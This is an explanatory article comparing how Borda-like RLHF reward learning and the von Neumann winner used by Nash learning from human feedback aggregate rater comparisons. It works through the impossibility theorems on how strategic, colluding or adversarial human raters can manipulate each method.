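# How Strategic or Adversarial Raters Can Manipulate Game-Theoretic Preference Aggregation, Compared with Borda-Like Reward Learning

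## How do Borda-like reward learning and the von Neumann winner turn comparisons into a policy?

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then use people's judgments of its responses to adjust it. Most of these judgments are comparisons, in which a rater reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method, uses a large set of comparisons to fit a score, called a reward, for each response. It then adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more likely. The adjusted model is called a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt.

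Two careful raters can want different things from a chatbot. Fitting one score to everybody's judgments settles such disagreements, so the training procedure works as a voting rule even if nobody chose it as one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research that treats it that way, using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

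RLHF aggregates preferences much like the Borda count, a voting rule based on points. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) instead aims at the von Neumann winner, a randomised outcome that voting theorists call a maximal lottery. Both methods are open to manipulation. A rater can misreport their opinion to pull the model their way, a group can coordinate its answers, and an attacker with enough accounts can submit comparisons that reflect nobody's opinion. How much they can achieve depends on how each method computes a policy from the comparisons.

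### Preference matrices, margins and cycles

For one prompt and a finite list of candidate responses, the preference matrix contains P(a, b), the share of raters who prefer a to b, for every pair of responses a and b. If there are no ties, P(a, b) and P(b, a) add up to 1. The margin M(a, b) is P(a, b) minus P(b, a). It ranges from −1, when every rater prefers b, to 1, when every rater prefers a, and M(b, a) is −M(a, b).

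*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five raters rank three answers to a question about their favourite colour. Two rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last.

| Share preferring the row to the column | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 5/5 | 2/5 |
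| Green | 0/5 | – | 2/5 |
| Blue | 3/5 | 3/5 | – |

Blue beats both red and green by three to two, a margin of 0.2 each time. Red beats green by five to zero, a margin of 1. Blue is therefore the Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to each of the others.

Some groups have no Condorcet winner. In another example from the same paper, Ana ranks red, blue, green; Bob ranks green, red, blue; and Carla ranks blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. The majority preferences form a preference cycle even though each rater's own ranking is consistent.

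How often cycles occur depends a good deal on the number of options. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) cites a review of 37 empirical studies from 1955 to 2009, which concluded that cycles are probably not widespread. It also cites simulations with 15 voters and a distribution of preferences commonly used in political science, in which a Condorcet winner existed in 98% of cases with three options and 59% with fifty. A language model can answer a prompt in far more than fifty ways, so the 59% figure is probably the better guide, though raters of chatbot responses may not resemble the simulated voters.

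RLHF and NLHF both use only the preference matrix, or in practice a noisy sample of it. If two populations of raters produce the same matrix, and the developer samples them in the same way, each method produces the same policy for both populations, regardless of which raters hold which views.

### How a fitted reward becomes a Borda count

Most developers get from comparisons to rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response y a number r(y) and predicts that a rater will prefer a to b with probability

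σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal rewards give a predicted win rate of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training finds the rewards that make the recorded comparisons most likely by minimising the sum of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all comparisons.

The model assumes that one set of true rewards exists and that raters deviate from it only by noise. When raters have different preferences, this assumption fails, but fitting the model still produces rewards. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that these fitted rewards rank responses by Borda count, which is a response's average win rate against the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward function that can assign any number to any response.

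The argument takes a few lines. At the best fit, no small change in r(a) can improve the likelihood, so the derivative of the loss with respect to r(a) is zero. For this loss the derivative is simply predicted wins minus observed wins, which gives, for every response a,

sum over b ≠ a of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = sum over b ≠ a of P(a, b).

The right-hand side is proportional to a's Borda count. Adding a half to both sides, for a's comparison with itself, turns the left-hand side into f(r(a)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(b)) over all responses b. The function f is the same for every response and always increases with t, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results, and the ordering theorem in nearly its present form to Anderson and others in 2009.

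In the colour example, red has 5 + 2 = 7 pairwise wins, blue has 3 + 3 = 6 and green has 0 + 2 = 2, so the fitted reward ranks red first. Solving the three equations gives rewards of about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green (only the differences matter). With these rewards, the model predicts that 58% of raters prefer red to blue, but 40% actually do. More data would not shrink this error, because the model has only one number per colour and the fit must match each colour's total wins. Red has more total wins than blue, so it gets the higher reward even though it loses to blue.

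Red beats blue only because of where raters place green, which has no chance of winning. Two raters rank red, green, blue, which puts red two places above blue and gives it a four-point lead. Three raters rank blue, red, green, which puts blue only one place above red and takes back three points, so red wins by one. If the first two raters had ranked green last, blue would have won by one point. The placing of a response that cannot win can therefore decide which of the others does, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives raters an incentive to misreport.

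There is still a case for red, because no rater puts it last, while two of the five put blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring widely accepted responses and penalising polarising ones. Critics reply that it favours bland responses.

Siththaranjan and colleagues checked their theorem on artificial data. They scored options on a scale from 0 to 1 and let a hidden coin flip decide whether any option above 0.8 was worth twice its value or nothing. The fitted rewards closely matched the Borda count but differed from the average value of the options.

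The second half of RLHF trains the policy to get a high reward, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. If the penalty is weak, the trained policy puts nearly all its probability on the Borda winner.

### Unequal sampling and restricted rewards

Developers do not draw pairs uniformly, because the candidate responses usually come from a language model that produces some kinds of answer far more often than others. Halpern and colleagues give a version of the theorem that allows for this. In that version, the fitted reward ranks responses by their average win rate against an opponent drawn from the same distribution as the candidates, so frequent responses count more as opponents. A response's comparison against itself counts as a tie.

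In the colour example, this is enough to change the winner. If green makes up a share g of the sampled responses, red's weighted score exceeds blue's by 0.5g − 0.1. Red therefore wins if g is above one fifth and blue wins if it is below, even though the five raters' opinions haven't changed.

Near-copies of a response have the same effect, since each copy is one more opponent. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, give a numerical example for Elo, the chess rating system, which uses the same logistic formula. Player A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo predicts that A beats C only about 63% of the time. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so a developer who collects comparisons on model output faces this problem from the start.

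The theorem's other condition, that each response's score can be set independently, also fails in practice. A real reward model is a neural network that scores all responses to all prompts with one set of parameters, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Ge and others (2024) about the simplest such case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response. Under this theorem, the fitted reward can rank one response above another even when every rater prefers the second. A true Borda count never reverses a unanimous preference. The reversal can happen because a model with few parameters mainly fits the feature directions that most affect the total loss, and the two responses may differ along a direction that affects it little. Later work extended the result to richer classes of reward.

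Some developers also clean their data before fitting the reward model. They collect several judgments on each pair and keep only the majority verdict. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. Blue wins two contests, red one and green none, so blue would win the colour example under this practice. Reward learning in general is therefore best described as "Borda-like", because the exact equivalence holds only for an idealised procedure and a given developer's pipeline can differ from it.

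### The von Neumann winner

NLHF starts from the same matrix and gives up the idea that each response needs a score. Consider a game for two players. Each names a response without seeing the other's choice, and the second player pays the first the margin of the first player's response over his own (a negative margin means that the first player pays). One player's gain is the other's loss, which makes the game zero-sum, and it is symmetric because both choose from the same list under the same terms. The players may randomise. If the first draws his response from a distribution p and the second from a distribution q, the expected payment is

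sum over a and b of p(a) · M(a, b) · q(b).

A von Neumann winner is a distribution p for which this sum is at least zero for every q. To verify this, it is enough to test p against each single response, because the result against a mixture is an average of the results against the responses in it.

A von Neumann winner always exists. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees each player in a finite zero-sum game a strategy that secures the value of the game. In a symmetric game that value is zero, because neither player has an advantage, and a strategy that secures zero is a von Neumann winner. Linear programming can find one in time polynomial in the number of responses.

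There is usually only one von Neumann winner. Brandl and colleagues note that it is always unique when the number of raters is odd and every rater has a strict ranking, and that only a negligible fraction of all preference profiles have more than one. The exceptions come from ties. If half the raters prefer a and half prefer b, every way of splitting the probability between the two is a von Neumann winner.

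If a response c beats every other response, it is the Condorcet winner, and the von Neumann winner gives it probability 1. A player who always names c never loses, so "always c" qualifies. No other distribution qualifies, because an opponent who always names c beats, on average, any player who sometimes names another response. In the colour example, the von Neumann winner therefore always picks blue, whereas the Borda count picks red.

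The two rules can only differ when there are at least three responses. With two, both reduce to a majority vote, which ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises pupils on college admissions and asks them whether they want to read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most of the pupils come from high-income families and would rather read something else. The minority needs the information badly, but a comparison records only which response someone prefers, not how strongly, so the fitted reward for mentioning the grants goes down. NLHF would do no better with the same two responses.

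The two rules can agree even when there are three responses. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making*, a 2021 paper that sets out the theory of maximal lotteries, gives an example with 900 voters in three equal blocs. From best to worst, the blocs rank the options 1, 2, 3; 1, 3, 2; and 2, 3, 1. Option 1 beats each rival by two to one, so it is the von Neumann winner. It also has the most Borda points, with 1,200 against 900 for option 2 and 600 for option 3.

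### What happens in a cycle

For three responses in a cycle there is a formula. Let a beat b by a margin x, b beat c by a margin y, and c beat a by a margin z, all of them positive. The expected margin of p must be at least zero against each response:

- against a: z·p(c) − x·p(b) ≥ 0
- against b: x·p(a) − y·p(c) ≥ 0
- against c: y·p(b) − z·p(a) ≥ 0

The first line gives p(c) ≥ (x/z)·p(b), the third gives p(b) ≥ (z/y)·p(a), and the second gives p(a) ≥ (y/x)·p(c). Chaining the three leads back to p(c) ≥ p(c), so every inequality must in fact be an equality. It follows that

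p(a) = y/(x + y + z), p(b) = z/(x + y + z), p(c) = x/(x + y + z).

The von Neumann winner gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. For Ana, Bob and Carla, all three margins are 1/3, so each colour gets a probability of 1/3. The Borda count ties the colours in this case and needs a tie-breaking rule.

The results are stranger when the margins in a cycle are unequal. For example, if nine of twenty raters rank a, b, c; six rank b, c, a; and five rank c, a, b, then a beats b by 14 to 6 (a margin of 0.4), b beats c by 15 to 5 (0.5), and c beats a by 11 to 9 (0.1).

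| Response | Borda points | Von Neumann winner |
|---|---|---|
| a | 23 | 50% |
| b | 21 | 10% |
| c | 16 | 40% |

The von Neumann winner gives c, the response with the fewest Borda points, 40% of the probability. That is four times as much as b gets, although fifteen raters, three quarters of the total, prefer b to c. This happens because the mixture has to tie with every response, and c is the only one that beats a. Anyone who finds this hard to defend to those fifteen raters has a fair complaint about the von Neumann winner, even if every rater is honest.

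A small change of opinion can also change the probabilities a lot. Suppose two of the six raters who rank b, c, a swap their last two places. Then a beats c by 11 to 9, which removes the cycle and makes a the Condorcet winner. Its probability rises from 50% to 100%, while its Borda points rise only from 23 to 25 and it stays in first place. Within a cycle, the probabilities change gradually. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) illustrates how a small shift in the weights of different population groups changes the lottery even when no majority changes direction.

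Adding or removing a response that ends up with probability zero doesn't change a maximal lottery. For example, adding green to a contest between red and blue, or removing it, leaves blue as the von Neumann winner. Maura-Rivero and colleagues count this protection against irrelevant alternatives among the advantages of maximal lotteries, but it doesn't cover a response that creates a cycle. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives a simple counterexample in which two out of three voters prefer the first option to the second, so the first has probability 1. A third option is then added that loses to the second and beats the first. If the margins are equal, each option now has probability 1/3, so the second option's probability has risen from 0 to 1/3 even though it gained no votes against the first.

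The von Neumann winner handles duplicate responses better than the Borda count does. An exact duplicate takes a share of the original's probability and doesn't change the probabilities of the other responses. But Halpern and colleagues caution that approximate duplicates, the kind language models produce, can still shift the lottery, however close they are to the original.

### From Kreweras to NLHF

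Germain Kreweras described maximal lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn worked out their theory in 1984. Brandl and colleagues list later rediscoveries by political scientists, economists, mathematicians and computer scientists. Several of these authors, including Kreweras, used only the sign of each margin, so a one-vote win counted as much as a unanimous one. Under that variant, each response in a three-way cycle gets a probability of one third, even in the lopsided cycle above. A developer who reduces the marks on each pair to a majority verdict before running NLHF gets the same variant.

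Brandl and colleagues gave probably the best theoretical argument for maximal lotteries, which rests on two conditions. The first is that if two separate groups of voters would each choose a given lottery, the combined group should be able to choose it too. The second concerns variants of one option, which every voter ranks next to each other. Adding variants should not change the other options' probabilities, and the variants should split their option's probability in the same proportions as in a vote among themselves alone. No deterministic rule in their framework meets both conditions, and maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that does. The first condition distinguishes Borda's rule from its rivals, so maximal lotteries share this property with Borda's rule while also electing Condorcet winners.

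The name "von Neumann winner" comes from machine learning, where Dudík and others used it in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015). A dueling bandit is a learning problem in which a program repeatedly picks two options and observes only which one wins. According to *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018), Dudík and others introduced the notion to overcome limitations of the Borda and Copeland winners. They also let the preference matrix depend on a context, such as a description of a web user, and defined the winner as a distribution over policies. This is close to the situation of a language model, with the prompt as the context.

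Munos and others applied the idea to language models in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (NLHF, 2023). NLHF trains a policy to produce responses that raters prefer, on average, to those of any opposing policy. In practice, the opponents are versions of the policy itself. NLHF uses a model of pairwise preferences instead of one score per response because scores force the responses into a single ranking and so can't represent a cycle. For a single prompt with finitely many responses, and without the usual penalty for drift from the starting model, the equilibrium policy is the von Neumann winner of that prompt's margin matrix.

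Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved this connection and then tried both methods on the colour example. They generated 2,048 artificial comparisons from the five raters' rankings and used them to train two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google, one with RLHF and the other with a self-play method of the NLHF family. The RLHF model answered red and the self-play model answered blue, each with probability close to 1. When they left green out of the data, both models answered blue. On a three-way cycle, the self-play model gave each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on one colour, green in that run, though nothing in the preferences favoured it.

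The experiment confirms that ordinary training can reach the outcomes the theory predicts when the answer is one of three words and the raters are simulated. There is less evidence for long answers from large models. In that setting, the preference matrix covers more texts than anyone could compare, so both methods have to use a learned model to estimate most of its entries.

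## What counts as manipulation, and can any rule prevent it?

In the simplest kind of manipulation, a single strategic rater marks some comparisons falsely to get a policy that suits them better. Many raters are contractors, and one with strong political opinions could do this during ordinary work. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of labelers who misreport their preferences to reinforce narratives they favour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists strategic and ideologically motivated labelers alongside inattentive ones, whose false marks can look the same in the data.

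Strategic raters can also coordinate. If a chatbot shows users two answers and asks which is better, a few thousand of them could agree on a forum to mark down one kind of answer. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, study how much probability a response can reach if all the raters who rank it first work together and change their reported rankings in any way, while everyone else's stay the same.

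An adversarial attacker doesn't need any preferences. They might control many accounts, or edit the records in a public dataset that developers download. They can choose individual comparisons to flip, which gives them more freedom than the strategic labelers studied by Kleine Buening and colleagues. Those labelers choose a false reward function and then mark every comparison as an honest, slightly noisy person with that reward function would. Researchers usually assume that attackers control some fraction of the samples. Some studies let attackers only flip comparisons, while others also let them alter the recorded features of the responses.

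Contributors can also manipulate the result without giving any false judgments, by adding responses to the pool. In the colour example, the share of green answers changed RLHF's choice. Contributors to a public dataset often supply candidate responses as well as judgments, so they could cause such a change on purpose.

The impossibility theorems are about a single strategic rater. They also apply to groups, because if one rater can manipulate a rule, so can a group that includes that rater. But a strategyproof rule, under which no single rater can gain by misreporting, may still reward collusion or let an attacker with enough accounts control the outcome.

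### Gaining from a lottery

If a rule always picks one response, a rater can easily tell whether a lie helped by comparing the winner with and without it. NLHF can produce a distribution over responses, so a lie may make both a very good response and a very bad one more likely. Whether the rater has gained then depends on how they compare lotteries over responses.

In *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*, Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022) consider a rater who ranks four responses a, b, c and d from best to worst. One policy always gives b, another gives a or d with equal probability, and a third gives b or c with equal probability. There are three standard ways to compare these policies.

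Stochastic dominance is the most cautious test. Under it, lottery p is at least as good as lottery q if, for every response x, p is at least as likely as q to return something better than x. "Always b" is at least as good as "b or c" because it only moves probability from c up to b. The test can't rank "always b" against "a or d", which is more likely to return both the top response, a, and the bottom one, d.

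Under pairwise-comparison preference, a rater compares one draw from lottery p with an independent draw from lottery q, and prefers p if its draw is better more often than it is worse. The lottery "a or d" gives a better result than "always b" half the time and a worse one half the time, so the two tie.

Calculating expected utility also requires knowing how much the rater values each response. Expected utility is the average of these values, weighted by the lottery's probabilities. The table shows two raters with the same ranking, one who likes b and c almost as much as a and one who cares about little except a.

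| Policies compared | Stochastic dominance | Pairwise comparison | Expected utility, values 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0 | Expected utility, values 1, 0.2, 0.1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always b / b or c | Always b | Always b | Always b (0.9 to 0.85) | Always b (0.2 to 0.15) |
| Always b / a or d | No verdict | Tie | Always b (0.9 to 0.5) | a or d (0.5 to 0.2) |
| b or c / a or d | No verdict | Tie | b or c (0.85 to 0.5) | a or d (0.5 to 0.15) |

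When one option stochastically dominates another, expected utility favours it for every set of values that fits the ranking, and pairwise comparison favours it too. When neither option dominates, expected utility and pairwise comparison can conflict. Suppose a rater values a at 1, b at 0.99 and c at 0, and can have either b for certain or a gamble with a 60% chance of a and a 40% chance of c. Pairwise comparison favours the gamble because it beats b 60% of the time, although its expected utility is only 0.6, compared with 0.99 for b. Pairwise comparison can also be inconsistent. In the table, "always b" and "b or c" both tie with "a or d", yet "always b" is better than "b or c".

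Despite these oddities, pairwise comparison suits the subject well. People use this test when they judge two chatbots by comparing one answer from each side by side. The von Neumann winner is defined by the same test, with a rater drawn at random from the population as the judge. But expected utility probably better describes the preferences of someone who will use the model for years and cares how bad its bad answers are.

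Each test gives its own version of strategyproofness. Under the version based on stochastic dominance, ranking honestly must give every rater a lottery at least as good as any they could get by lying, whatever values lie behind their ranking. If the two lotteries can't be compared, the lie counts as a successful manipulation, because the rater would gain from it under some of those values. Strategyproofness under pairwise comparison is easier to satisfy, so proving it impossible is a stronger result.

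### Rules that pick one response

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved the best-known impossibility theorem in this field. It covers any rule that picks a single winning response from raters' rankings without using chance. If raters may hold any ranking, and at least three responses could win depending on the rankings, then the rule is either manipulable or a dictatorship, in which one fixed rater's favourite always wins.

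The Borda count, with a fixed way to break ties, is such a rule and is not a dictatorship, so with three or more responses, a rater can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking. With two responses, the theorem doesn't apply, and a majority vote is strategyproof because a rater can do no better than vote for the response they prefer.

One common proof starts with a rater who changes the winner from a to b by changing their report. If the old report was honest, the rater must prefer a to b, or they would have gained by lying. If the new report is honest, they must prefer b to a for the same reason. The winner can therefore change from a to b only if the rater has moved b from below a to above it.

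If every rater ranks a first and b last, a wins. If the raters then move b to the top one after another, b wins by the end, so one rater's move must have changed the winner. The longer part of the proof uses a third response to show that this pivotal rater gets their favourite whatever the others report.

### Random dictatorship and other lotteries

Allowing chance helps, but only to a limited extent. *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (Brandt, Lederer and Romen, 2022) presents Gibbard's 1977 theorem for lotteries, which uses stochastic dominance to define strategyproofness. The theorem states that every strategyproof rule is a mixture, with fixed probabilities, of two types of simpler strategyproof rule: unilaterals, which depend on only one rater's ranking, and duples, which choose between only two fixed responses.

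The proof depends on what happens when a rater swaps two neighbouring responses, x and y, and changes nothing else. If the ranking is cut anywhere except between x and y, the same responses lie above the cut before and after the swap. Swapping must not raise the total probability of those responses if the old ranking is honest, and swapping back must not raise it if the new ranking is honest. The total therefore stays the same at every such cut, so only x and y can change in probability, and the probability of the one that moved up can't fall.

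A rater can reach any ranking through a series of such swaps, so their influence consists of small transfers of probability between pairs. Gibbard showed that these transfers split into a part that depends on one rater's ranking alone (the unilaterals) and a part that depends only on how the raters order one pair (the duples).

The most important rule of this kind is random dictatorship, which draws one rater at random and outputs their favourite response. In the colour example, it outputs blue with 60% probability, red with 40%, and never green. A rater can't gain by lying, because their report matters only if they are drawn, and then the rule outputs whatever they named.

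Gibbard showed that random dictatorship is also the only option left if the developer adds one modest requirement, that the rule never output a response when every rater prefers the same alternative to it. A duple fails because it must choose one of its two responses even if every rater prefers a third. If the rule treats all raters alike, each must have the same chance of being drawn.

Relaxing the requirement slightly doesn't change much. Suppose there are ten responses and the rule may give a unanimously rejected response a probability of up to 1%. A theorem of Brandt, Lederer and Romen implies that the rule must still be a mixture with at least 90% of its weight on random dictatorship.

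Dropping the requirement altogether allows rules such as one that draws a pair of responses at random, then a rater at random, and outputs whichever of the pair that rater prefers. Each response's probability is then proportional to its Borda count. In the colour example, red has probability 7/15, blue 6/15 and green 2/15. This randomised Borda rule is strategyproof, and a developer can compute it from the preference matrix. RLHF is therefore manipulable because its training step puts nearly all the probability on the response with the highest Borda score, not because it uses Borda scores.

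The randomised rule gives far too much probability to bad responses. With m responses, even one that every rater ranks first is chosen with probability only 2/m, or 2% if there are a hundred. A similar rule draws a pair of responses and outputs the majority's choice, which makes probabilities proportional to Copeland scores instead. It also gives a Condorcet winner a probability of 2/m, and Brandt, Lederer and Romen proved that no strategyproof rule can guarantee it more.

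Random dictatorship can't produce a compromise, because a response that everyone ranks second gets no probability. Raters can also gain from some kinds of collusion. Suppose one rater ranks a, c, b, another ranks b, c, a, and both value their favourite at 1, c at 0.9 and their last choice at 0. If the draw picks one of them, each can expect 0.5 when both are honest, but each gets 0.9 if they agree to name c. A group that shares a favourite can't gain this way, since its favourite gets exactly the group's share of the population. Similarly, an attacker who controls 30% of the accounts can give a chosen response 30% of the probability.

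### Why the preference matrix is not enough

RLHF and NLHF can't imitate random dictatorship because they use only the preference matrix, which doesn't show who ranks what first. Kim and colleagues prove this with two populations.

| Population | Rankings, best to worst | Random dictatorship gives 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | One third each: 1, 2, 3; 2, 1, 3; 3, 1, 2 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| B | Two thirds: 1, 2, 3. One third: 3, 2, 1 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 |

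In both populations, two thirds of the raters prefer response 1 to response 2, two thirds prefer 1 to 3, and two thirds prefer 2 to 3. Their pairwise preference matrices are therefore identical, but random dictatorship gives response 2 a third of the probability in A and none in B.

The matrix does limit how many raters can have a given favourite. Everyone who ranks a response first also prefers it in every pair, so the share of raters who rank it first can't exceed its lowest win rate. For response 2 that limit is one third, which both populations satisfy, so it doesn't distinguish them.

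A method that uses only the shares in the matrix treats all raters alike. By Gibbard's theorem, the only strategyproof rule that treats raters alike and avoids unanimously rejected responses is the uniform random dictatorship. Together with the example, this means that no method based on the matrix can both be strategyproof and avoid unanimously rejected responses, if strategyproofness is judged by stochastic dominance. To get around this, a developer would have to record which marks came from which rater, or ask each rater to name a favourite.

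Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They prove that a single model can reproduce the average effects of random dictatorship, and that ordinary RLHF on pooled comparisons can lead to such a model under certain conditions. The results differ because their deployed model only ever chooses between two options, whereas a chatbot that writes free text has many more, and because they assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features. With two options, the share of raters who prefer one is also the share who would name it as their favourite, so the matrix contains everything needed for random dictatorship.

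### Electing Condorcet winners

A rule is Condorcet-consistent if it chooses the Condorcet winner with probability 1 whenever one exists. The von Neumann winner is Condorcet-consistent, and that property alone conflicts with strategyproofness under stochastic dominance. Brandt, Lederer and Romen show the conflict with three raters, and the colours from the earlier cycle can illustrate it.

Suppose Ana's true ranking is red, green, blue, while Bob ranks green, red, blue and Carla ranks blue, green, red. Green beats each rival two to one, so it wins with certainty. Ana can bury green by reporting red, blue, green. Her lie creates the cycle, and the von Neumann winner then gives each colour a one-third chance. Other Condorcet-consistent rules may divide the probability differently, but they must give at least one colour a positive chance in the cycle. Whichever colour that is, one of the three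 raters ranks it first and can do what Ana did.

Whether Ana gains depends on the test. If red is worth 1 to her and blue 0, she prefers the lottery to green when green is worth less than a half, so strategyproofness under stochastic dominance fails. Under pairwise comparison, the lottery beats green a third of the time and loses to it equally often, so the two tie and Ana has no reason to lie. This left open the possibility that Condorcet-consistent rules are strategyproof under pairwise comparison, even if not under the stricter test.

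Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong proved that two kinds of rules cannot prevent manipulation when there are four or more responses. Their first theorem covers every Condorcet-consistent rule, provided that the number of raters is odd and at least five. The second covers every rule that treats raters alike (anonymity), treats responses alike (neutrality), and is efficient, meaning that no other lottery is at least as good for every rater and better for someone, judged by pairwise comparison. The second theorem holds for three or more raters, except four or six. The von Neumann winner satisfies all of these conditions, so both theorems apply to it.

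The proof for Condorcet-consistent rules uses five raters and four responses. It starts with a set of rankings that has no Condorcet winner, where the rule chooses responses a, b, c and d with probabilities p(a), p(b), p(c) and p(d). Three other sets of rankings each differ from this one in a single rater's report, and each has a Condorcet winner, which the rule must choose with certainty.

In one of these, b wins, and the rater whose report differs ranks a first and b second. This rater could lie to reach the lottery. To prevent that, a must be no more likely than everything below b put together, so p(a) ≤ p(c) + p(d). The neighbouring rankings in which a wins and those in which d wins give two more conditions in the same way. Together they read

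p(b) + p(c) ≤ p(a) ≤ p(c) + p(d) ≤ p(b).

The chain begins with p(b) + p(c) and ends with p(b), so p(c) must be zero and the other three probabilities must each be 1/3. Brandt and his co-authors then take another set of rankings without a Condorcet winner, where a similar chain forces a, b and c to have probability 1/3 each. The two sets differ in only one rater's ranking. In the second set, this rater prefers d to c, and by submitting their ranking from the first set instead, they replace a one-third chance of c with a one-third chance of d. This misreport benefits the rater, which contradicts the assumption that the rule was strategyproof. For larger odd numbers of raters, the proof adds pairs with opposite rankings, who cancel out in every majority contest.

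This result is hard to dismiss on the grounds that pairwise comparison is a strange way to judge lotteries. Every link in the chains compares a lottery with a guaranteed outcome, which is the easiest case to judge, and the final lie raises the rater's expected utility whatever values they attach to the responses.

The proof of the other theorem shows that the theorem's conditions force the rule to choose any response that more than half the raters rank first. A separate lemma shows that no such rule can be both efficient and strategyproof under pairwise comparison.

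The same paper proves, as a corollary, that with at least four responses, no rule is strategyproof under pairwise comparison if it meets three conditions: it uses only the margins, it chooses a response with certainty if everyone ranks it first, and it gives the same result if every rater is replaced by the same number of identical copies. The Borda winner and the von Neumann winner both meet these conditions, so the corollary applies to both RLHF and NLHF.

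When there are only three responses, a rule can prevent manipulation. For an odd number of raters, it picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise picks each response with probability one third. Richard Potthoff proposed this rule in 1970. The von Neumann winner can still be manipulated with three responses, as a five-rater example in the paper shows.

To see why it works, suppose a rater ranks *a* first, *b* second and *c* third. Lying can't make *a* win or stop *c* from winning, because the rater already ranks *a* first and *c* last. It can only switch the outcome between *b* for certain and the even lottery, which tie under pairwise comparison.

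This rule gives the same result as the variant of the von Neumann winner that uses only majority verdicts. The agreement has little practical use because few prompts have only three possible responses.

### What strategyproofness costs

A developer might accept random dictatorship, or something like it, if the resulting model were good enough. Kleine Buening and colleagues measure a policy by its welfare, the average reward it gives the k labelers. They proved that any strategyproof RLHF method will, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the best possible welfare, even with more data. With ten labelers, the method may lose nine tenths of the best possible welfare.

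For deterministic policies, the argument uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Suppose there is one prompt, and each labeler's reward is 1 for their favourite response, just under 1 for their second choice and close to 0 for the rest. A strategyproof training method would then give a strategyproof voting rule, which by the theorem must either be a dictatorship or only ever choose between two responses.

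A dictatorship does badly when the dictator's favourite is everyone else's last choice and the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favourite. The dictator's favourite produces a total reward of about 1, while the second choice would produce almost k. A rule restricted to two responses can do even worse, since the labelers may not like either.

Random dictatorship is strategyproof and has no fixed dictator, so Kleine Buening and colleagues treat randomised policies separately. In their hard case, k labelers have different favourites but share the same second choice. Choosing that compromise would give a total reward of almost k, whereas random dictatorship outputs one labeler's favourite, for a total of about 1. A duple, which is a rule limited to two fixed responses, might include the compromise, so the proof uses K versions of the problem, each with a different compromise. Duples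 must give at least one of these compromises a probability of no more than 2/K.

If rewards are never negative, random dictatorship also always achieves at least 1/k of the optimum, because each labeler has a 1/k chance of being drawn and getting the response they most prefer. The limit is therefore exact for this rule.

The proof has a weak point for randomised policies in general. It treats strategyproof rules as mixtures of duples and dictatorships, but under Gibbard's theorem they are mixtures of duples and unilaterals, and a unilateral need not be a dictatorship. For example, a rule could draw a labeler and output that labeler's first or second choice with equal probability. This rule is strategyproof, and in the hard case it picks the compromise half the time, which gives about half the possible welfare instead of 1/k of it.

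For rules that use only rankings, placing the compromise lower in each labeler's ranking closes this gap. Suppose each labeler has j − 1 private favourites, all worth nearly 1 to them and nearly nothing to anyone else, and ranks the shared compromise in place j, though it is worth nearly 1 to everybody. A strategyproof rule can't give a lower place more probability than a higher one, so the unilateral part of the mixture gives place j at most 1/j of the probability. As j and the number of responses grow, the compromise's share approaches zero, and the welfare ratio falls to 1/k again.

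The other weak point is harder to repair. The voting rule in the proof is guaranteed to be strategyproof only for labelers with those particular rewards, but Gibbard's 1977 theorem requires strategyproofness for every set of values that fits the same ranking. A randomised policy could respond to how strongly labelers prefer one response to another, and the argument as written doesn't clearly cover such policies. The 1/k bound is therefore secure for deterministic policies and for randomised policies that use only rankings, but less certain for randomised policies that also use preference strength.

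The worst case is also rather artificial, because it needs as many favourites as there are labelers, each worth almost nothing to everyone else. People who want a chatbot's answer phrased in slightly different ways have different favourites, but most would be nearly as happy with somebody else's, so random dictatorship loses little. Kleine Buening and colleagues themselves propose a method based on medians, which handles only some kinds of problem and is only approximately strategyproof, in exchange for better welfare.

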